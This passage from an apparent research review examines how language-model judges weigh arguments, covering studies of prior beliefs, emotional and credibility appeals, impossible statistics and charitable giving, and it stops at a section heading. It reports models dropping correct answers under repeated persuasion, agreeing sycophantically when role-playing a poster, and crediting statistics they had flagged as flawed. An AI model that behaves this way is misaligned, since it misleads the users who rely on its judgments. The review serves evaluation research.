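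The judge and debaters probably agree on some of these questions. One is whether a criminal court judge should take a bribe. One side has better arguments on that question, so a consistent verdict isn't necessarily biased. The model judge also had to identify both the more convincing debater and "the right stance", and name the stance in its final answer. With these instructions, it had reason to combine its own opinion with the arguments, as in a Bayesian posterior.

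The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the arguments that went against the writer's belief, and judged them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who work harder and tell more elaborate stories, but they doubt that it applies to AI. A simpler possibility is that models supply more support for an unpopular side because it needs more.

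The side with the better-rated arguments therefore tended to lose the debate. We would expect this if the choice of winner depended partly on the conclusion, while questions about clarity and evidence directed attention to the text. But different models rated the arguments and chose the winner, so the difference may come from the models. Having the same model do both would settle this.

In some debates, the second speaker saw the first speaker's argument before replying and had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker had more to respond to and nobody could answer the final speech, so this advantage may be partly deserved, unlike a preference for whichever of two finished texts comes second.

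### Questions without a consensus

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested whether a model that refuses to take sides when a user asks for its opinion is also a safe judge for controversial topics. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models answered each question, with "debatable" as an option. The models also judged answers or debates in which other copies of the same model argued for each side. As judges, they could declare a tie, either by saying so or by giving both answers the same score from 0 to 10.

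The table shows how often they stayed neutral on 100 controversial questions about public policy and similar topics.

| Model | Answering the question | Choosing the better answer | Scoring each answer | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 26% | 64% |
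| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

A neutral judge can still find one answer to a question better than another, just as a teacher with no opinion on vegetarianism can prefer one essay about it. The low percentages therefore do not prove bias by themselves. Some of the judges' reasons are more worrying. The judges favoured vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons, preferred watching sport on television because it is convenient, and tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. These reasons are about the topic, although a judge could have taken them from the answers it read.

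Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models are debating, because each judge declared ties about equally often with different debaters. But a judge could declare ties at a steady rate and still change its verdict on who won, so the repeated verdicts in the study of moral dilemmas are better evidence of a fixed view.

When the researchers replaced the full answers to an open question with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores. The bleach statement also contained no argument, but it stated an accepted fact and got a 6. The two studies used different prompts and models, but this difference is what one would expect if the extra points came from agreement with the claim.

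### People's beliefs and models' beliefs

People gave both bleach sentences the lowest score, but they do not always separate an argument from its conclusion either. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* lists agreement with prior beliefs among the shortcuts people use to decide which arguments to trust. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) found that readers' prior beliefs had more effect than the debaters' language on who was persuaded. A judge that has to predict an audience's reaction therefore needs to consider the audience's beliefs.

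The judge's own beliefs are a poor substitute. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models, including o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one of the original experiments, people read arguments about oil drilling or immigration and rated those for their own party's position as stronger, but only after learning that the parties were sharply divided on the issue.

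The models did not reproduce this pattern. For every version of each experiment, the researchers measured how much stronger people found the arguments in favour than the arguments against, and compared this with the same measure for models. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, the rank correlation between models and people (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. In another, on tax cuts and a bill called the Student Success Act, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.18, close to no relationship. Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out.

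Pate and colleagues also compared opinions about each policy with ratings of the arguments. The two correlated more closely in people (tau of 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second) than in any model (at most 0.77 and 0.66). The closer correlation in people could mean that strong arguments changed their opinions, or that their opinions influenced how strong the arguments seemed.

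## Which appeals sway models more than they sway people?

Models seem to give more credit than people do to arguments that combine reasons, emotion and someone's credibility, and less to arguments that offer only emotion. Both findings come from Chen and colleagues' study of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, the most direct comparison of models with people so far. The first is based on about 900 replies and the second on about 60.

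Tan, Niculae and colleagues had collected the discussions for *Winning Arguments* (2016). *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) dates them from January 2013 to May 2015. Chen and colleagues kept only direct replies to a post, and counted a reply as successful only if it won a delta without further discussion. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then judged each reply separately, playing the role of the poster, and were told that a substantial adjustment of the view was enough.

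### Judges that accept and judges that refuse

The kappas given earlier ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Models with similar kappas made opposite mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, although the posters had accepted exactly half. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B also accepted too many, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B accepted too few. MiniMax-M2.5 made both kinds of mistake equally often, but it gave the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5% of the replies.

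Nobody asked human outsiders to predict the same deltas, so it's unclear how much better a person would do. Tan, Niculae and colleagues found that success on the forum also correlates with the order in which people join a discussion, which the models could not see. People also disagree with one another. On a different task in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers who compared debaters had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.188.

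### How each appeal fared

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1, which was not one of the judges, label which of logos, ethos and pathos each reply used. The table shows how often four kinds of reply succeeded.

| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Changed the poster's view | Accepted by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos alone | 1.0% | 41.67% | 24.34% |
| Ethos alone | 0.2% | 30.77% | 29.65% |
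| Ethos and pathos | Under 2% | 42.86% | 49.08% |
| All three | 15.2% | 57.08% | 65.93% |

By design, half of the replies won a delta, so the average for people is 50%. Purely emotional replies did worse than average with people too, but much worse with models.

These percentages are based on few replies. Pathos alone accounts for about 60 of the 6,032 replies. People accepted about 25 of those (41.67%) and the models about 15 on average (24%), a difference of about ten replies. A 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 30% to 54%. The models' rate lies outside it, which suggests a real gap, but the gap could be as small as 6 points or as large as 30.

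Only about a dozen replies used ethos alone, too few to support any conclusion. Fewer than 100 combined ethos with pathos, too few to distinguish a 6-point gap from chance. The 9-point gap for replies with all three appeals is much more reliable, because the margin of error on the human rate there is only about 3 points.

That last group complicates the claim that models underrate emotion, because its replies contain pathos and the models accepted them more often than people did. The evidence for underrating therefore concerns replies that offer only emotion, and the models may be reacting to the missing reasons as much as to the emotion.

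The extra acceptances may not be due to credibility either. Replies with three appeals are probably longer than average, and length was the strongest predictor of success with both people and models. The average across models also depends on which models the researchers chose, since a lenient judge such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite will exceed the human rate for most kinds of reply.

### What the labels cover

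GPT-5.1's labels were reasonably reliable overall. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, while GPT-5.1 agreed with them at kappas of 0.57 and 0.74. But a random sample of 100 replies should contain about one that uses only pathos, so we can't tell from this check whether GPT-5.1 identified that category correctly. If it mislabelled 1% of the replies, there would be as many mistakes as replies in the whole category.

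Emotion is also hard to separate from reasoning. One example of pathos in the labelling prompt is an argument that antibiotics should not be prescribed widely because their spread will threaten the next generation. That may frighten a reader, but it is also a claim about consequences. Pathos is uncommon in hand-labelled data too. In *Persua*, people found it in 135 of 1,034 supporting statements from the same forum, and ethos in 79.

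Chen and colleagues' definition of pathos includes both fear and empathy, which may affect people differently. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) put the two in separate categories when they used a model to label ten strategies in the forum's replies. Conceding a point was the strongest positive predictor of a delta (a coefficient of 0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (0.39). "Emotional appeals and manipulation", a category that included personal attacks, had a coefficient of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. If people respond mainly to being understood, a judge that discounts fear but recognises empathy could agree with them fairly well.

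The forum results on ethos are just as mixed, so they can't show whether models overrate personal experience or cited authority. Na and DeDeo (2022) found in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* that personal experience was among the kinds of argument most likely to change a view on the forum. But Freeborn and colleagues' credibility category, which covers expertise, authorities and quoted sources, had no clear association with success (0.07).

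All these figures are also observational. People who write emotional replies may differ from other writers in skill or tact, and pairing replies to the same post does not remove such differences.

### New words, confident words and links

Chen and colleagues also measured nine features of the posts and replies and estimated how each related to success. An odds ratio above 1 means success was more likely when a text had more of the feature, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely. The table shows eight of the nine features.

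| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident wording in the reply | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |
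| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

People and models disagreed most clearly on vocabulary. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post tended to be more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models. The difference in vocabulary is 1 minus the number of words the post and reply share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, ignoring common words such as "the". If they share 20 of 80 distinct words, the difference is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75.

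Chen and colleagues interpret a high score as novelty. People who post an opinion have probably considered the points in their own post, so a new point is more likely to persuade them, while a model may reward a reply for staying on the subject. But the score depends on wording, so a reply that says "vehicle" where the post said "car" counts as more novel without adding a new idea.

Confident expressions such as "certainly" and "nothing" made arguments slightly more persuasive to people (1.07) but had no detectable effect on models (1.01). The gap is small, though, and finding a significant effect for people but not for models does not establish that the two effects differ.

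Chen and colleagues list formatting among the features that models favour, but its estimated effect was almost the same for people. The difference in statistical significance could reflect the amount of data, because the analysis had about 48,000 model verdicts and only 6,032 human ones.

Links made arguments more persuasive to both people and models, but the effect was slightly smaller for models. This is some evidence against the idea that models overrate every sign of credibility. But a link is only a rough sign that an argument cites a source, since it can lead to a medical study or a joke.

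### Facts, values and policies

Chen and colleagues found that the gap between people and models was about as wide on questions of value as on questions of fact or policy, even though emotion seems most relevant to value. Kappas were similar for posts defending all three types of claim, and the models did not consistently become more accepting or more resistant on any of them.

The test could easily have missed a difference. All the kappas were close to zero, so one type of claim could hardly score much lower than another. The labels were also uncertain, as the two researchers who classified 100 posts by hand agreed with a kappa of only 0.45. If many posts are mislabeled, a real difference between the types will look smaller.

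### Playing the poster or watching from outside

All eight models were harder to persuade when they judged the same replies in the role of an outside observer instead of the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies as the poster but about 20% as an observer, and gave the same verdict in both roles only 41% of the time. Its agreement with people did not improve, because as an observer it wrongly accepted fewer replies but wrongly rejected more.

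People tend to err in the opposite direction, expecting persuasive messages to affect others more than themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster agrees with the argument it is shown, as sycophantic models do, and that this effect is weaker when the model plays an observer. Another possibility is that a model playing an observer reasonably predicts failure, because most replies on the forum win no delta and the prompt did not say that half of the replies in the test had won one.

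The change of role affected some appeals more than others. Acceptance fell by 23.5 to 26 percentage points for replies that used logos, and by 14 to 20 points for the rest. The drop was smaller for replies that used only pathos, partly because their acceptance rate started at 24% and couldn't fall by 26 points. It ended between 5% and 10%. Pathos was the least successful appeal in both roles, so role-playing doesn't explain its low acceptance rate.

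As observers, the models also responded more like people to most of the measured features. For example, a long post no longer made them so much harder to persuade. The exception was reply length, where the gap between models and people widened.

### Changing only the emotion

Chen and Eger (2025) varied emotion directly in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* and found a smaller gap between models and people. They started with 250 pairs of English or German arguments, each made up of an emotional and an unemotional argument for the same side. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer, the plain one to be more emotional, or both. Raters gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content.

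People and 11 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, compared each original argument with a rewritten version and chose the more convincing one or called a tie. If the rewritten version was more emotional and was judged more convincing, emotion had helped the argument.

People's verdicts stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection of arguments, and the models' in about 48% to 68%, depending on the model. When a model's verdict did change, emotion usually helped. With people, the direction depended on the material:

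- In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points.
- In arguments from an online debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often (18% each).
- In German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics often call for factual evidence.

These results are compatible with the forum study's because the two studies measure different things. The rewritten arguments kept their reasons when their tone changed, whereas the forum replies that used only pathos gave no reasons. Chen and Eger's raters also said which argument they found convincing, while the forum's posters reported that they had changed their minds.

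In both studies, models predicted individual verdicts poorly. They scored 0.32 to 0.49 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and guessing among the three possible answers gives about 0.33. This can happen even when a model's overall rates are similar to people's. Suppose a person and a model each keep their verdict in 60% of cases, favour emotion in 22% and penalise it in 18%. If their reactions are unrelated, they will match in only 44% of cases (0.60² + 0.22² + 0.18²).

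The prompt could also reverse the effect. When it included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model penalised emotion more often than they rewarded it, perhaps because the sample led them to treat emotion as a fallacy.

### Emotional pressure on factual questions

Models also respond weakly to emotional appeals when someone tries to talk them out of an answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave nine models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as psychology, history and physics. They then sent the model three messages in a row, arguing for a wrong answer if it had answered correctly and for the right answer if it hadn't.

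One question was what a functional analysis of behaviour is meant to identify. The logical message for the wrong answer was based on the purpose of scientific analysis, and the evidence-based one cited a study in a psychology journal. A third message warned of chaos, wasted resources and a damaged reputation. These warnings are irrelevant to which answer is right, so a model should ignore them.

Across all the kinds of message, persuasion overturned 51% of GPT-4o's correct answers on these knowledge questions and 79% of the average model's. The figures comparing appeals combine these questions with a second set about harmful requests. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repeating the wrong answer overturned 32% of correct answers, while evidence-based messages overturned 41%, logical ones 40%, and emotional ones 34% to 35%. Most of the effect therefore came from repetition alone. Emotion added only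 about 2 points, and evidence added nearly 9.

For the seven smaller models, repetition alone (76%) worked better than evidence (74%) or logic (73%), and emotional messages worked worst (66%). Adding an argument did not make these models easier to persuade, and an emotional argument may have distracted them.

Tan and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show that models respond less to emotion than people do. They also measured whether a model changed its own answer, which is different from judging how persuasive an argument is. The models' stronger response to evidence doesn't show good judgment either, because the messages that overturned correct answers used evidence to support false ones.

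### When emotion deserves credit

A judge is right to ignore appeals to fear in a psychology quiz, but not everywhere. For example, a speaker who makes residents afraid of Mill Road is giving them an accurate sense of the danger if six cars have hit pedestrians there, but is manipulating them if nobody has ever been hurt there.

In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) asked people to rate whether the emotion was justified in 1,176 pairings of an emotional argument with a description of the situation. About half the arguments and half the descriptions were real, and models had written or altered the rest. People mostly found the emotion justified. Their ratings depended mainly on whether its strength matched the seriousness of the situation and whether it was socially acceptable. When two arguments addressed the same situation, the more emotional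 one got the lower rating in only 21% of cases, so a judge that penalizes strong emotion in itself would often disagree with people.

GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted these ratings weakly, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.35. Individual raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Their correlations averaged between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on the question, even after the researchers dropped the two raters in each group of five who agreed least with the others. The models' task was easier, because they were predicting the group's combined rating rather than one person's.

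People's reactions to emotion are not always a good standard for models to copy. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), models reworded arguments to make them more emotional. Readers found the new versions only slightly more convincing, but their score for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%.

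## How do models weigh statistics and concrete examples?

Statistics can give a source more influence over a language model even when the numbers are impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed this in over a million trials with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. There is much less evidence on concrete examples. No published experiment appears to have had a model score two arguments that differ only in whether they use an example or a statistic.

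### Four sources and an impossible number

In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and then gave its own estimate. The chats came from three professions. Investors wanted to know what share of its customers a company keeps, marketers wanted to know how much an advertising campaign earned per dollar spent, and health officials wanted to know what share of a county's residents had a disease. The sources were a senior colleague, an institution such as a bank, an outside party such as a customer, and an analyst.

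The researchers varied how the analyst supported the estimate. These were the main versions in the investors' chat:

- a bare claim that the company keeps 75% of its customers
- the claim plus the method, an analysis of 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts
- the claim and method plus a valid 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%
- the claim and method plus an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%

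Two other versions described the analysis in technical jargon that didn't suit the question.

A sample of 2,400 accounts can't produce an interval as narrow as the analyst's. The standard error of a 75% share is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval would require about 8 million accounts.

The flaws in the other chats are harder to spot. The marketing analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to choose which seven see the advertisements. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the advertisements had no effect, so the smallest this test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. The health analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

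### How far one source pulls the estimate

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a *source preference index*:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus),

where the consensus is the average of the other sources' values. An index of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's value. Suppose the analyst gives 75% and the others give 45%, 48% and 45%. The consensus is 46%. If the model estimates 65%, the index is (65 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 19/29 ≈ 0.66.

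A high index can be reasonable, because an analysis of 2,400 accounts deserves more weight than a senior colleague's hunch, and the other sources gave few details of their methods. The fairest test is whether impossible statistics give the analysis more influence than the description of its method alone. They should not, and they might reasonably reduce trust in the analyst.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Unsuitable jargon, by contrast, gave the analyst little more influence than a bare claim, so sounding technical was not always enough to persuade the models.

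### Spotting a flaw and acting on it

The 74% is an average, and the figure varies widely between chats. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over the six models. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%. The last column shows how often the models named the specific flaw when they reviewed the analyst's message alone.

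| Chat | Bare claim | Method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 23% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 99% |
| Marketing | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% | 8% |
| Public health | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% | 78% |

In the investors' chat, where the flaw is easiest to see, statistics with an impossible interval added about 5 points to the analyst's share, and valid statistics added about 18. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the impossible interval added at most one point, close to the zero it should have added.

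The marketing result mostly reflects missing knowledge, since the models rarely recognised the flaw even when they saw the message alone. The clearest evidence that models can spot a flaw and still fail to act on it comes from public health. Five of the six models named that flaw at least 75% of the time when they saw the message alone. But in the chat, the analyst had more influence when citing the impossible correlation of 0.97 than when citing the valid one of 0.71.

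The two tasks differed in their prompts as well as in the number of sources. For the isolated message, the researchers told models to act as statistical reviewers and identify problems. In the chat, they asked only for an estimate. The models acting as reviewers also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the right flaw.

Sometimes a model questioned the impossible statistics but endorsed the analyst anyway. Pradhan and Goley could read the reasoning of five models, all except GPT-5.4. In the investors' chat, these models questioned the statistics in 12% to 29% of trials, and they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those trials. In the other two chats, they questioned the statistics in at most 6% of trials.

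In one trial, the analyst's figure was 49% and the consensus was about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index of 0.82 to 0.91. This choice is partly defensible, because the 2,400 accounts are still evidence even if the interval was misreported. The same reasoning doesn't justify Opus 4.5's response in a public health trial, where it suspected that the 0.97 correlation was a statistical artefact and then listed it among the analysis's strengths.

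The researchers also asked which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate. In the investors' chat, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only the method, 98% when it included valid statistics and 52% when the statistics were impossible. Asking directly about credibility may help a model act on an obvious flaw. It did not help with the impossible correlation, a subtler flaw, and Opus 4.5 chose the health analyst 100% of the time in that case.

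Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by an average of only 0.018, although such conflicts should affect how much a reader trusts a source. Adding a method and valid statistics to a bare claim changed it by 0.445.

### Telling models to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tried three extra instructions. The first, to think carefully and critically, made little difference. The second, to verify each source's statistics and flag any that didn't make sense, reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones. The third was a checklist of the kinds of error used in the experiment, such as too much precision for the sample size. The table shows the index with and without the checklist.

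| Model | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

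The checklist made all six models somewhat better at distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones. The average gap between the weight they gave to each widened from 0.04 to 0.18. The other effects varied between models. GPT-5.4 trusted valid statistics only slightly less with the checklist, while Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trusted them much less. Qwen and OLMo gave impossible statistics more weight. The researchers conclude that even the checklist produced blanket suspicion instead of discernment, which describes Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 best but is too strong for the results as a whole.

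Asking a model to look for faults predictably makes it suspicious in general. The statistical reviewers found something to criticise in every valid claim, and a model that receives a similar instruction in the chat may do the same. The instructions also put the analyst at the greatest disadvantage, because only the analyst reported an interval, a p-value or a correlation that a model could check, while the senior colleague offered just a hunch. A debate judge with the same instructions might penalise the speaker who presents the most evidence.

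A real user could not rely on the checklist anyway, because writing it required knowing which errors the sources would make.

### What the models' internal activity adds

A model might fail to use its knowledge because it checks the statistics but doesn't use the result, or because it never checks them. To find out which, Pradhan and Goley trained *probes* on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of a text from the numbers inside the model as it processes that text. The researchers trained each probe on one profession and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by memorising particular words.

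On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes for distinguishing suitable methods from unsuitable jargon scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. Probes for distinguishing valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56, but they reached 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's message alone. This suggests that the models register something about the numbers in isolation but don't check them while combining four sources.

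The scores for isolated messages overstate how well the probes worked, because the researchers counted a consistently wrong probe as a successful one. A probe trained on the health messages misclassified every investor message and still scored 1. The models may therefore have separate signals for impossible numbers in different kinds of text, with no shared signal across them. The impossible investor message also included a p-value that the valid one lacked, so a probe could have detected the extra number instead of the flaw.

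The researchers also compared four stages of OLMo 3's training. The difference in influence between suitable methods and unsuitable jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Their explanation is that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training does little to teach a model to check them.

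### From estimates to essays

These experiments tested how models combine sources, but a judge grading an essay doesn't have to produce a number or reconcile four people's views. Grading one essay is more like the review task, in which models caught the obvious error almost every time. The bigger risk in grading may be false alarms, since a model told to look for statistical errors could mark down sound essays.

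Judging a debate is closer to the chat, because the judge has to compare each speech with several others while also considering relevance, objections and style. Suppose one speaker at the Mill Road meeting says that a study of 40 roads found that cameras cut injuries by 30%, with a confidence interval of 29.99% to 30.01%. The results for the chat suggest that some judges would give credit for the false precision, but nobody has measured how much it would add to a debate score.

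Pradhan and Goley didn't test people, so their study can't show that models are easier to fool than people. They also didn't include anecdotes, so the study doesn't show whether models prefer numbers to stories.

### Stronger and weaker evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models become more confident when the evidence is better. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions with supporting passages that always contained the right answer. The passages came in stronger and weaker versions that differed in one of four ways:

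- a reputable source or an anonymous post
- specific details or general remarks
- recent findings or older ones
- a controlled experiment or a witness's observation

Both models reported more confidence with the stronger version in all four comparisons, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The difference is in the right direction, since a controlled experiment should have a higher likelihood ratio than a casual observation.

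Accuracy did not reliably improve (p = 0.486), but a model could copy the correct answer from either version, so this isn't a failure to weigh evidence. The results for detail are more worrying, because the models were more confident but less accurate with detailed passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the answer harder to find. The models were also more confident but less accurate with reputable sources, while recent and experimental evidence raised both confidence and accuracy.

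A model's reported confidence may not reflect how it chooses its answer. Stronger evidence did not reliably raise the probability that the models assigned to the words of their answers (p = 0.758). The models may partly have learned that people speak confidently about experiments and detailed reports.

In a related test, some passages gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. On the science questions, these passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%, but its reported confidence fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.90, so it used the answers without treating the guesses as good support. On mathematics questions, by contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.99 when it was given faulty working that ended in the right answer. Both models date from early 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

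### Specific details and added numbers

If detail makes a model more confident, it might also make a model judge choose the wrong text. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for such preferences. As in the CALM tests, a second model rewrites one of two answers to exploit a suspected bias, and the judge chooses again. Here, the second model always rewrites the incorrect answer, and the system records the bias as real if the judge then makes more errors.

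A rewrite that targeted "numerical bias" raised the error rate of Qwen3 8B from 37.1% to 41.3%, about 26 more mistakes in 620 pairs. Errors rose on knowledge and reasoning questions but fell slightly on programming ones. A rewrite that targeted length raised the error rate more, from 36.7% to 43.5%, so some of the effect of numbers could come from the words around them.

The closest result to a test of examples comes from a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B. The system reported that this judge preferred specific information to general information, hands-on examples to theoretical explanations, and detailed claims to accurate but vaguer ones, even when the details were false or unverifiable. This is weak evidence because the judge was wrong 48.6% of the time before any rewriting, which is close to guessing. The system counts any increase in errors, however small, so chance could account for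 some of these findings.

People may notice the same features in a text and still disagree about how much they matter. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed on 92% of comparisons of single attributes, such as specificity, vividness and the use of examples, but on only 62% of overall choices. Most of the pairs had already divided judges, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be higher. A model judge that correctly identifies the more specific text could still give specificity more weight than a particular reader would.

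Adding statistics to a false argument doesn't always make it more persuasive to a model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, out of correct answers. They used plain false messages and versions that GPT-4o had reworded either to include statistics or to sound polite. Averaged over the models and three sets of questions, the attempt failed on 33% of questions with the plain messages, 38% with the statistical versions and 41% with the polite ones.

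Rewording alone could explain why statistics seemed to make the messages less persuasive, as the polite versions show. The statistical versions were slightly more persuasive than the polite ones, most consistently on medical questions, where all six models gave in to statistics more often, by 2 to 6 percentage points. A human check found that some of the statistics contradicted one another, which may have weakened them.

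### One person or many

The study that comes closest to directly comparing a story with a statistic is about charity. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described with numbers. It used 51,955 trials. In the basic task, a model played an evaluator for a charity and allocated between $0 and $5 after reading about a crisis.

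The models gave more to the single named victim on average, by 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If allocations had a standard deviation of $1, the victim would receive 22 cents more. An analysis of earlier human experiments found an effect of about 0.10, but a large later replication with hypothetical donations found none, so the typical human effect is uncertain.

The average combines opposite reactions from different models. The effect reached 1.56 in one model trained to follow instructions, while models specialised in reasoning tended to favour the group, with an effect as low as −0.85. Unlike training models to reason, asking them to think step by step raised the average effect, from 0.15 to 0.41. Only an instruction to reason about the greatest overall benefit reliably removed the effect.

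These results don't show that a model would score a story above a statistic in an essay. Someone can find a report about millions of hungry people convincing and still prefer to give $5 to one child, for whom the money might make a visible difference. Besides the type of evidence, the messages differed in emotion and in the number of people who needed help.

A sympathetic individual doesn't always sway models. In *Judge AI* (2026), models decided legal cases in which one party was more sympathetic for legally irrelevant reasons. The models ignored the sympathy, as law students had in an earlier experiment, although it influenced professional judges. The law gave the models a clear reason to disregard sympathy, which they don't have when asked to allocate charity money.

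An argument that features one person isn't necessarily misleading either. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find passages in news stories that might bias readers, counts a story about one person as biasing if it pushes for action and the article leaves out the wider figures. A story about one child who died of a preventable disease would count if it stood alone, but not if the article also reported how many children die of the disease each year. By this rule, the speaker at the Mill Road meeting could keep the story of the neighbour's son and add the number of accidents on the road.

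Other research compares individual cases with summary figures without asking for moral judgments. *Base-rate neglect* is the error of ignoring how common something is in general when details of one case are available. *CogBias* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 made this error about as often as people do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), 20 models chose between gambles presented either as probabilities or as a history of individual outcomes. Reasoning models made similar choices in both formats, but conversational models chose quite differently. A conversational model acting as a judge might therefore react differently to "nine of ten offices improved" than to ten short reports with the same overall result.

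We can't tell from these experiments whether a model judge gives a statistic or an example more credit than people do. Hoeken's three arguments for the Dutch cultural centre would be a good basis for a test, because they are equally long and people have already rated them. But a model may have read about that experiment in its training data, so a researcher would need to change the towns and numbers and have new readers rate the revised arguments.

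## How much does an expert's name or title count?

The Dutch rail passengers believed a professor's unsupported opinion about as readily as a large study. To test whether a model judge responds to a title the same way, researchers must keep the text fixed and change only the name attached to it. This is rarely possible with everyday arguments (hardly any ChangeMyView replies relied on credibility alone), so most of the experiments use invented labels.

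### One text, several authors

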